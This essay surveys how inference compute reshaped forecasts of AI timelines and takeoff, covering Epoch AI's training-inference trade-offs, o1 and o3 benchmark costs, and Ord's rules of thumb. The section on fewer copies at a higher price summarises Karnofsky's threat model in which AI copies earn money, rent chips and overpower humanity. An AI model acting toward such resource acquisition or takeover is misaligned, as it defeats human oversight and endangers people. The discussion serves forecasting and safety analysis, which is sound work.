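# How test-time compute changed forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

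## The 2023 estimate of how training and inference compute trade off

AI models use computation in both training and inference. Training compute is the computation used to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the training data. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Researchers count both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The totals are so large that people usually compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it runs through its parameters once for each token it produces, so longer answers take more compute and bigger models take more compute per token.

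For years forecasters mostly watched training compute. *AI scaling*, from Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development), still stated in late 2026 that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. A forecaster could therefore guess how much training compute human-level AI would take and project when somebody could afford it. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called timelines. Takeoff refers to both the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI and the speed of that transition.

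*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do 100%. The underlying report, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that this would require an increase of four orders of magnitude in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the median simulation, the increase took three years.

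Inference matters here because of two kinds of overhang, meaning existing capacity that nobody is using yet. A deployment overhang is the ability to run many copies of a new model at once on the chips that trained it. Holden Karnofsky, quoted in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, estimated that the computing power behind the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects millions. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* objected early on that cheap copies after an expensive training run are "far from obvious", and that for an extremely large model somebody might have to build new computers first.

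An inference overhang is capability that an existing model would show if given more inference compute than usual. In Davidson's version, if nobody could train human-level AI by about 2035, the world would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI then available, and developers might use that compute to boost weaker systems until they could automate AI research. Davidson thought this alone could easily shorten timelines by about five years, assuming human-level AI needs 10³⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms. The effect is smaller if the training requirement is lower.

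How much extra inference could actually buy was, at that point, mostly a guess.

### Exchanging one kind of compute for the other

Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of this trade-off using Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which learns a game by playing against itself. AlphaZero systems can also use compute during play, through Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and uses the network to find promising branches. Searching a bigger tree generally makes play stronger.

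Jones varied the search tree from 1 node to 512 on a 9×9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let the system play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, down to the minimum of a single-node tree. Jones had expected improvements to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one substituted for the other so easily. The paper's explanation is that search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. For any one network, though, the benefit of a bigger tree followed an S-shaped curve and flattened out.

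Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, so it was an open question how far these findings applied to language models. In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson addressed that question for Epoch AI in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They estimated a "span" for each of five techniques, meaning how far a developer can reduce either training or inference compute by increasing the other while keeping performance the same. They counted only the range over which the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1. Resampling has two rows below because its span depends on how easy it is to check an answer.

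| Technique | Bill it raises | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Training | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM |
| Pruning | Training | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Inference | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM |
| Resampling, expensive checking | Inference | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM |
| Resampling, cheap checking | Inference | 3 OOM | 6 OOM |
| Chain of thought | Inference | no estimate | no estimate |

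Overtraining departs from a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) derived from more than 400 training runs in *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*. They found that to get the best model from a given amount of training compute, a developer should double the training data whenever the model doubles in size. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. But the rule ignores inference compute. A developer who expects many users can train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends, which uses training compute less efficiently but reduces the compute needed for each token at inference. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime can save 17% of total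 compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. Further cuts to inference compute require disproportionately more training compute. Matching Chinchilla with 1 OOM less inference compute takes 2 OOMs more training compute, which is already outside the efficient span in the table.

Pruning also makes the model smaller, by deleting parameters that contribute little. The span of this tradeoff grows slightly with scale. Monte Carlo tree search instead allows less training in exchange for more search, as in Hex. Its span drops suddenly towards zero as a system approaches perfect play.

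Resampling means asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, works this way, and Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more inference compute would let it perform as well with 1 OOM less training compute. Resampling can replace much more training compute when answers are easy to check and wrong attempts do no harm, as with formal proofs or programs that have to pass automatic tests. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, a thousand independent tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give over 99%. An automatic checker can then find the few correct answers, which would otherwise be hard to pick out from thousands of wrong ones. For easily verifiable tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 6 OOMs more inference compute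 could replace 3 OOMs of training compute, though they warned that this estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude and deserves scepticism. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

The last technique, chain of thought, has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The 2023 estimate doesn't include a figure for it because developers at the time could either use it or not, but couldn't adjust how much the model did. That became possible only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1. In hindsight, the missing figure is the main gap in the table.

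The 2023 estimate's rule of thumb was that each technique it covered saves about 1 order of magnitude (OOM) of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. For newer models, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that 1.4 OOMs of inference compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an extra OOM of inference compute often improves performance as much as an extra 0.5 to 1 OOM of training compute.

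Villalobos and Atkinson found that, in at least some cases when two techniques were combined, their savings added up, though they didn't expect this to hold in general. Overtraining and pruning both work by shrinking the model, so using one reduces the savings from the other, whereas overtraining and MCTS combine well. They estimated that combining techniques would save 2 to 3 OOMs in total, and less on tasks that don't break down into steps.

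### Why a million times more is sometimes affordable

A factor of a million is plausible because training takes far more compute than a single inference. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. One inference, a single pass through the network that yields one token, takes about 3×10¹¹ FLOP. The training run therefore used about as much compute as generating a trillion tokens.

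Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 3×10¹⁴ FLOP. Scaling that up by the full 6 OOMs, a factor of a million, gives 3×10²⁰ FLOP, which is a thousandth of the compute used in the training run. A company that badly wants one particular proof can easily afford that.

Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million users who each send one 1,000-token query a day. Over a year, that makes about 1.1×10¹⁴ tokens, or 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP for a model like GPT-3, which is about 110 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Using 100 times more compute on every query would bring the year's total to the equivalent of 11,000 GPT-3 training runs. Using a million times more would bring it to 110 million, which no company could run.

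The same arithmetic determines how many copies of a model can run at once. Villalobos and Atkinson note that one inference takes roughly the square root of the compute used in training. If that holds, a model from a training run 100 times larger needs ten times as much compute per token, yet the chips used for that run can generate ten times as many tokens as before. The deployment overhang should therefore grow as models do. But if each task needs 100 times more inference to reach the desired quality, those chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so drawing on the inference overhang uses up the deployment overhang.

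### The argument for an inference overhang

Villalobos and Atkinson's main conclusion for forecasting is that a company with many users could run a much stronger version of its model at a much higher cost per task, but the public mostly won't see it. Inference is the main cost for such a company. At Google, inference took 60% of all machine-learning compute in sampled weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Companies like this will therefore use every technique that makes inference cheaper and limit their use of those that make it more expensive. They could still use the stronger version internally, perhaps to speed up their own research, or sell it to a few customers.

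The size of the overhang depends on where current models fall on the tradeoff between training and inference compute. GPT-3 and its contemporaries were near the middle. They needed more inference compute because their developers had neither overtrained nor pruned them, but less because they did no search or chain of thought. Villalobos and Atkinson guessed that GPT-4, then a few months old, was closer to the end with low inference compute. If so, extra inference might in some cases let it match a model with 2 OOMs more training compute, which was about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, leaving aside better algorithms. For some tasks, then, current models could offer a preview of the next generation's capabilities.

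The argument about incentives is good, but the measurements behind it are rather limited. The 2-OOM figure assumes that the gains from different techniques can be combined, and there was no figure at all for chain of thought. Epoch AI's companion study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, provided some support. It surveyed improvements that developers can add after training, such as better prompts, tools, and ways of choosing among several answers. These typically improved results on the relevant benchmarks by as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Setting one up took less than 10% of the compute used in the original training, and often less than 0.1%. Inference compute rose by up to about 100 times in some cases, but in most it didn't rise at all. So deployed models had unused capability, and using a good part of it required finding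 the right method rather than a bigger budget.

### Why the two bills should come out about equal

If training and inference compute can substitute for each other, a lab has to decide how much of each to use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) gives a simple answer. Let T be training compute and I the total inference compute across all users. Suppose 1 OOM more of T always permits 1 OOM less of I at the same performance. Then performance stays the same as long as the product T × I equals a constant, K.

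The lab wants to minimise T + I. Since I = K/T, this sum equals T + K/T. Its derivative, 1 − K/T², is zero when T² = K, so T = √K and I = K/T = √K. The lab therefore uses the least total compute when T = I.

If a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, its total is 101. With ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute, the total would be 10 + 10 = 20, and the lab's users wouldn't notice a difference.

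The exchange rate need not be one for one. If β OOMs of training replace α OOMs of inference, the best share of compute for training is α/(α + β). At the AlphaCode rate of 1.5 OOMs of inference for 1 of training, that share is 60%. The best split would give one more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the rate were more than ten to one, and no rate in the 2023 table is close to that.

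The result requires that the lab can still trade training compute against inference compute near the point where it operates, though not across many orders of magnitude. But a lab might already have overtrained and pruned as far as those methods go and still find that inference dominates its costs, in which case it can't make the trade any further. The derivation also assumes that the lab knows in advance how much its customers will use the model.

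Actual spending seems to roughly match the prediction if all research compute counts as training. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, after research took more the year before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. But research compute goes mostly to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If T means final runs alone and that share held in 2025, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for inference as for training, and the prediction failed. The derivation doesn't settle whether T should also include experiments, which help make the eventual model better.

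Epoch AI later applied the same exchange rate to takeoff. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, and can also train a better model that gets more out of each unit of inference compute. If training compute (T) and inference compute (I) trade off one for one, output is proportional to T × I, so doubling both quadruples output. If AI systems could make chips themselves, growth would then speed up with every doubling. Epoch AI expects this to last for only a limited number of doublings, because every task requires a minimum amount of computation and more training eventually stops helping.

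## What o1 and o3 implied for capability jumps and takeoff, 2024 to early 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which had the adjustable chain of thought missing from the 2023 estimate. OpenAI trained o1's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models. In its long chains of thought, o1 could correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and abandon approaches that weren't working.

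OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a contest for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of percentage points.

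GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement therefore came on the first attempt. Repeated attempts helped more when there was a way to check the answers. A version of o1 trained further for programming scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

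### The o3 runs and their price

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3's results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much compute. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones, and it cut the error rate roughly in half.

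The often-quoted price of $3,000 a puzzle comes from the first published figures. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. The more expensive setting used 172 times as much compute, which works out to about $2,900 a puzzle. ARC Prize later switched to the prices of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists the cheaper setting at $200 a puzzle at those prices, which would put the more expensive one above $30,000. The current figure for the more expensive setting is $4,560, or 57 million tokens at $80 per million. All of these estimates use other models' prices, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 wasn't the version ARC Prize had tested. The released model scored 60.8% for $0.50 a puzzle.

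ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so at the current estimate o3's best run cost roughly 900 times as much as human labour. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on the same benchmark for $1.88 a puzzle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. The paper estimated that costs fell 390-fold from o3 to GPT-5.2 and attributed most of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at negligible cost, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Harder tests were still expensive to run. Evaluating GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unexplained rules, cost close to $20,000.

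### How much training the new method replaced

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, then divided the compute at which the curve reached o1's score by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about nine. The estimates across that benchmark and two mathematics benchmarks, including a similar comparison between two of Anthropic's Claude models, ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about ten. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

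Epoch AI's estimate is rough because Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and it ignored other algorithmic improvements over the same period. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks mostly contain questions with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best, so a tenfold gain on these tests doesn't imply a tenfold gain on office work.

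Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of the new training from the effect of the extra tokens. The two contributed about equally, so if together they multiplied performance by ten, each multiplied it by about three. The training is a one-time cost for the developer, while the extra tokens add to the cost of every task.

### Jumps after a model's release

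Tests at a model's release used to give a fair idea of what it could do until the next big training run. Reasoning models made those tests less reliable, because users could now apply far more compute to a hard problem, and developers could apply new reasoning methods to models already released.

*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, an early response to o1, raised concerns about the second possibility for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company might release a model because it seems about as safe as existing ones. If outsiders then reproduce o1's method and apply it to those parameters, the model could become much stronger than the company had allowed for, and the company can't take back the copies. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that such a jump could be equivalent to using ten times the training compute on some tasks, for a small fraction of the original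 training cost.

The philosopher Toby Ord looked at what happens when people simply spend more. His February 2025 essay for Forethought gave a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses extra inference with one that had more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and then given 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more inference compute. The extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 OOMs of training, so the model performs like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that need closer oversight, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. The model's training compute is below both thresholds, but the extra inference makes it perform like a model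 above both without retraining.

The result depends heavily on the rate of 0.7, which Ord took from a range that starts at 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, the model performs like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 1 it performs like one trained with 10²⁸. The Claude figures suggest a rate of 0.4 to 0.5, because extended reasoning used 10 to 20 times as many tokens and was worth about half an OOM of training.

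Using ten thousand times more inference would raise the cost of an answer from one cent to $100, a small price for a single valuable or dangerous task. Ord expected the first such jumps to involve a small number of important tasks. In a revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he added that this could help someone who steals a model. The thief would still need enormous amounts of compute to compete with the developer, but not to get help with one chemical or biological weapon.

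Ord's main caveat is that many ways of using more inference compute reach a plateau, after which adding more doesn't help. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial work by researchers, but Ord thought labs were making quick progress. He pointed out that o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without levelling off. But they are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show what 10,000 times more compute does for either one. The two o3 runs are a cleaner test, and there 172 times more compute added 12 percentage points. By October 2025 Ord was writing that gains often level off after a few OOMs, which would put the 4-OOM example near or past the limit. He also softened his original conclusion that inference scaling was "breaking" compute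 thresholds, saying instead that it would "complicate" them.

### Fewer copies at a higher price

If human-level AI needs a lot of inference for each task, its arrival should be less abrupt, because fewer copies could run at once. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036 and takes much more computing power to train than to run. It estimates that several hundred million copies could then be run, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google or Intel. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number might grow explosively. Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity this way without being any cleverer than people.

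The argument depends on copies being cheap to run. Ord replied that if each task takes 100 times more inference, only 1% as many copies could run, or several million. Ryan Kidd, whose January 2025 post had quoted Karnofsky's estimate, used o3's price as a guide and supposed that advanced models might cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than expected. That would leave several hundred thousand copies, or roughly the workforce of one or two very large companies. Kidd became less worried about a huge number of fast AIs and slightly more worried about a smaller number that reason better than any human.

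The loss could also show up as lower speed. Amodei expects copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each one must produce 100 times as many tokens before it acts, it would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. Ord treats fewer copies and slower copies as roughly equivalent, since the chips do the same amount of work per day either way.

The 1% figure is a simplification, because a model that gets its ability from more training also takes more compute to run. By Ord's rule, 2 OOMs of inference are worth 1.4 OOMs of training, or a training run 25 times larger. By the square-root relationship between training and inference compute, the bigger model needs about five times as much compute per token. A fixed number of chips could therefore run a fifth as many copies of the bigger model as of the original, or a hundredth as many copies of the original using extra inference. That makes the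 gap 20-fold rather than 100-fold. But a developer who did the bigger run in the same time would also have 25 times as many chips, enough to run five times the original number of copies, which makes the gap 500-fold.

Forecasters had generally expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human workers, so a developer could deploy them at a large profit and spend it on more chips. Ord argued that these systems might instead cost more than the people they could replace, at least for a while. In that case, safety researchers could study them and political leaders could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy.

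ARC-AGI is a small example of how long that expensive period might last. In December 2024 the best AI result cost hundreds of times more than human labour. Fourteen months later, in February 2026, Opus 4.6 got a better result for less than half the human price. Prices may fall more slowly for real jobs than for puzzles that every lab is trying to solve, but a government planning to use the delay probably shouldn't count on it lasting several years.

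### Using expensive answers to train the next model

A developer can also use the extra inference during training, which may reverse the effect on takeoff. Gwern Branwen made this case in a comment under Kidd's post, arguing that o1 was worth more to OpenAI as a source of training data for its successor than as a product. Willison (2025) republished part of the comment on 16 January and credited it to Branwen.

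A reasoning model may try many wrong paths before it solves a hard problem. Its developer can remove the wrong paths and train the next model on the clean solution, so that it solves such problems with less searching. Branwen therefore thought a high running cost was a reason not to sell the model. Instead of serving customers at 1,000 times the usual cost, a lab could keep training until a better model cost 100 times as much, then ten times, and eventually less than the original. Branwen also cited Jones's finding that extra search helps immediately, but the gains soon level off and further improvement requires a better network.

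The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At the start it knew nothing about the game beyond the rules. Training alternated between two steps, which Ord calls amplification and distillation:

- **Amplification:** Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move they use Monte Carlo tree search, which calls the network thousands of times. This produces better moves than the network would choose alone, at a much higher cost.
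- **Distillation:** The developers train the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner. The network can then choose better moves without searching.

The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the next round of training improves the network again. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. It reached its plateau after 40 days and 29 million games.

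At that point, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Lee was at 3,739 and the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was at 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Distillation had made professional-level play possible with very little compute, so a developer could run many copies of that version. The other 2,130 points still depended on search, which required more compute during play.

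Ord described how the same loop might work for language models. A lab would start with a model like GPT-4o, have it reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than a major pre-training run. If the loop worked, the final model would be highly capable without needing much inference compute, so it would again be possible to run the large number of copies in Karnofsky's argument.

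There were several reasons to doubt that it would. Ord thought the loop might plateau quickly, or that each new model might need many more parameters to absorb what the last one had worked out, making it more expensive to run. The loop might also need too many rounds, or each round might take too long, and solving the engineering problems could take years. Feedback is another difficulty, because every game of Go has a winner and a computer can check a formal proof or run a program, but no such test exists for a book summary. Another commenter raised this objection with Branwen. For essays, Ord suggested generating many, revising them several times and keeping the best, but this only works if the lab can tell which ones are best. Branwen also acknowledged that reasoning training might be a one-time boost to benchmark scores.

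By October 2025, Ord could cite reports that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to train o3, which is at least one round of the loop. But xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, and Ord saw little sign that this had improved the model's performance much. He called that evidence inconclusive.

If the loop does work, outsiders may not notice. Compute used in the loop counts towards the AI Act's threshold, but as Ord reads the Act, oversight begins only when a company deploys the model. A lab could therefore go through several rounds in private while the public used a much weaker model. Policymakers would have less reason to prepare, and the eventual release would be a bigger shock. Ord proposed requiring labs to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones.

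### The first reaction of forecasters

Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive barely moved. In January 2025, Kidd checked Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, and Manifold, a prediction market. After o3, the Metaculus forecast for "Strong AGI" came forward by about a year, to mid-2031, but it had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. Manifold's forecast moved from 2030 to 2029, but it had also been fluctuating. Kidd thought timelines were largely unchanged, perhaps a year shorter.

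Kidd suggested that forecasters had already partly allowed for inference scaling, since chain of thought wasn't new. That's plausible, because Davidson's 2023 model had included the possibility that developers would use spare chips to boost weaker systems. But forecasters on both websites gave only an arrival date. They could have become much more worried about hidden progress inside labs, or much less worried about hundreds of millions of copies, without changing the date they gave on either site.

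## The case that the gains would be brief, narrow and costly, 2025 to early 2026

During 2025, several researchers gave reasons to expect less from reasoning models than o1 and o3 had suggested. They argued that labs would soon be unable to expand reasoning training much further, that the gains would come mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and that the best results would cost too much to use.

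### How long reasoning training could keep growing

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI asked how much further labs could scale up the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. OpenAI had used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1. Labs could make jumps that large because they had started from a low base. The best public evidence of this was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as o1. Its reinforcement learning took roughly 6×10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

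Once reasoning training is as big as the largest training runs, it can only grow as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. The gap between reasoning training, at 6×10²³ FLOP, and the largest runs, at 10²⁶ FLOP, is 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If reasoning training grows tenfold every three months, it gains 0.33 OOMs a month while the largest runs gain 0.05, so it catches up in 2.2 ÷ (0.33 − 0.05), or about eight months. If it grows tenfold every five months, it takes about fifteen. After that, its growth drops from between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year to fourfold, and Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

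There was little evidence. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got impressive scores with less than 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, but it had first learned from another reasoning model's examples, so it is weak evidence about o3. Labs might run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of chips. But if most of the progress came from better data and algorithms, it could continue after compute growth slowed.

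Reinforcement learning seems to have caught up with pre-training on time or early, reportedly by Grok 4 in mid-2025. A slowdown is harder to find. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 161 in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. By the autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A gain of five points in a few months doesn't look like stagnation. But two scores can't establish a yearly rate, and they may not be strictly comparable because Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November.

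Another measure is the time horizon, which METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post still predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, for the same reason as You.

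The slowdown didn't come on schedule, possibly because the underlying models also grew. Nesov guessed on the forum LessWrong that the largest reasoning models went from perhaps 600 billion parameters in September 2025 to 10 or 20 trillion a year later. If that's roughly right, labs had other ways to improve their models when reasoning training stopped growing so fast.

### Where answers are easy to check

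Matthew Barnett, also at Epoch AI, expected reasoning models to become superhuman at what he called pure reasoning tasks, but thought most economically valuable work would take much longer to automate.

The argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts, each judged a success or failure. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, can easily check thousands of attempts at once. A robot arm loading a dishwasher may need several minutes for one attempt. Answers to Barnett's pure reasoning tasks are easy to check, and the tasks rely on knowledge that is plentiful in pre-training text. Video editing has neither advantage, because much of an editor's skill isn't written down and someone with good taste has to judge the result. Barnett thought most jobs were more like video editing, and that AI research involved too much experimental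 feedback for reasoning models to automate all of it within a few years.

Barnett gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would surpass the best human mathematicians at proving theorems. The AI would have 30 days to prove or disprove any given mathematical statement, and would have to succeed more often than any individual human could.

A year before that deadline, the mathematical half of the forecast looks likely to come true, and may have been too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, described an automated system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a previously open question about how much quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof assistant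 Lean accepted it. AI has made similar progress on software where tests can check the result. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes agents completing very large programming projects of this kind, well beyond a day's work for a person.

AI has improved more slowly at ordinary work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do his own job, and it failed every task. One task was to analyse some data and write a publishable article about it. Claude Opus 4.5's article looked fine on the surface, but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of managing that task by the end of 2026.

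Epoch AI then expanded the exercise into a larger test. It gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that topped the capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

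Even in programming, AI work that passes automatic tests often falls short of what the job requires. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse as tasks get messier. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than to a day's work by an experienced colleague.

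So Barnett got the order right, but the gap may be closing faster than he expected, because a model that meets two-thirds of an employer's criteria is already useful to someone who can supply the rest. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five American workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

### What longer answers contribute

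The argument about cost came mainly from Toby Ord. His case that there would be fewer copies of the first human-level systems depended on each task staying expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of the longer answers that training makes worthwhile.

Ord (2025) plotted scores against the number of tokens used and drew a trend line through the reasoning model's results. The gap between the ordinary model's score and that line at the same number of tokens is the gain from reasoning training. The rise from there to the top of the line is the gain from extra tokens. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the training added 6 percentage points. Using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On two other benchmarks, Ord put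 the extra tokens' share at 63% and 92%.

Epoch AI had found a more even split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it converted the gains into equivalent training compute, whereas Ord counted percentage points. Both splits are a little artificial, because older models like GPT-4 gained little from being asked to think for longer, so the extra tokens were worth buying only because of the training. Ord accepts this, but he is concerned about the part of the cost that recurs with every task.

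More training might still have reduced the need for long answers, but Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this would take an impractical amount of compute. In the two charts OpenAI published with o1, a roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so matching a gain from inference takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

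Reinforcement learning compares even less well with pre-training. At the AlphaCode exchange rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for 1 of training, a pre-training run 100 times larger is worth 1,000 times more inference. By Ord's ratio, matching that gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Labs could manage the first few orders of magnitude because they began with so little reinforcement learning, but Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer answers.

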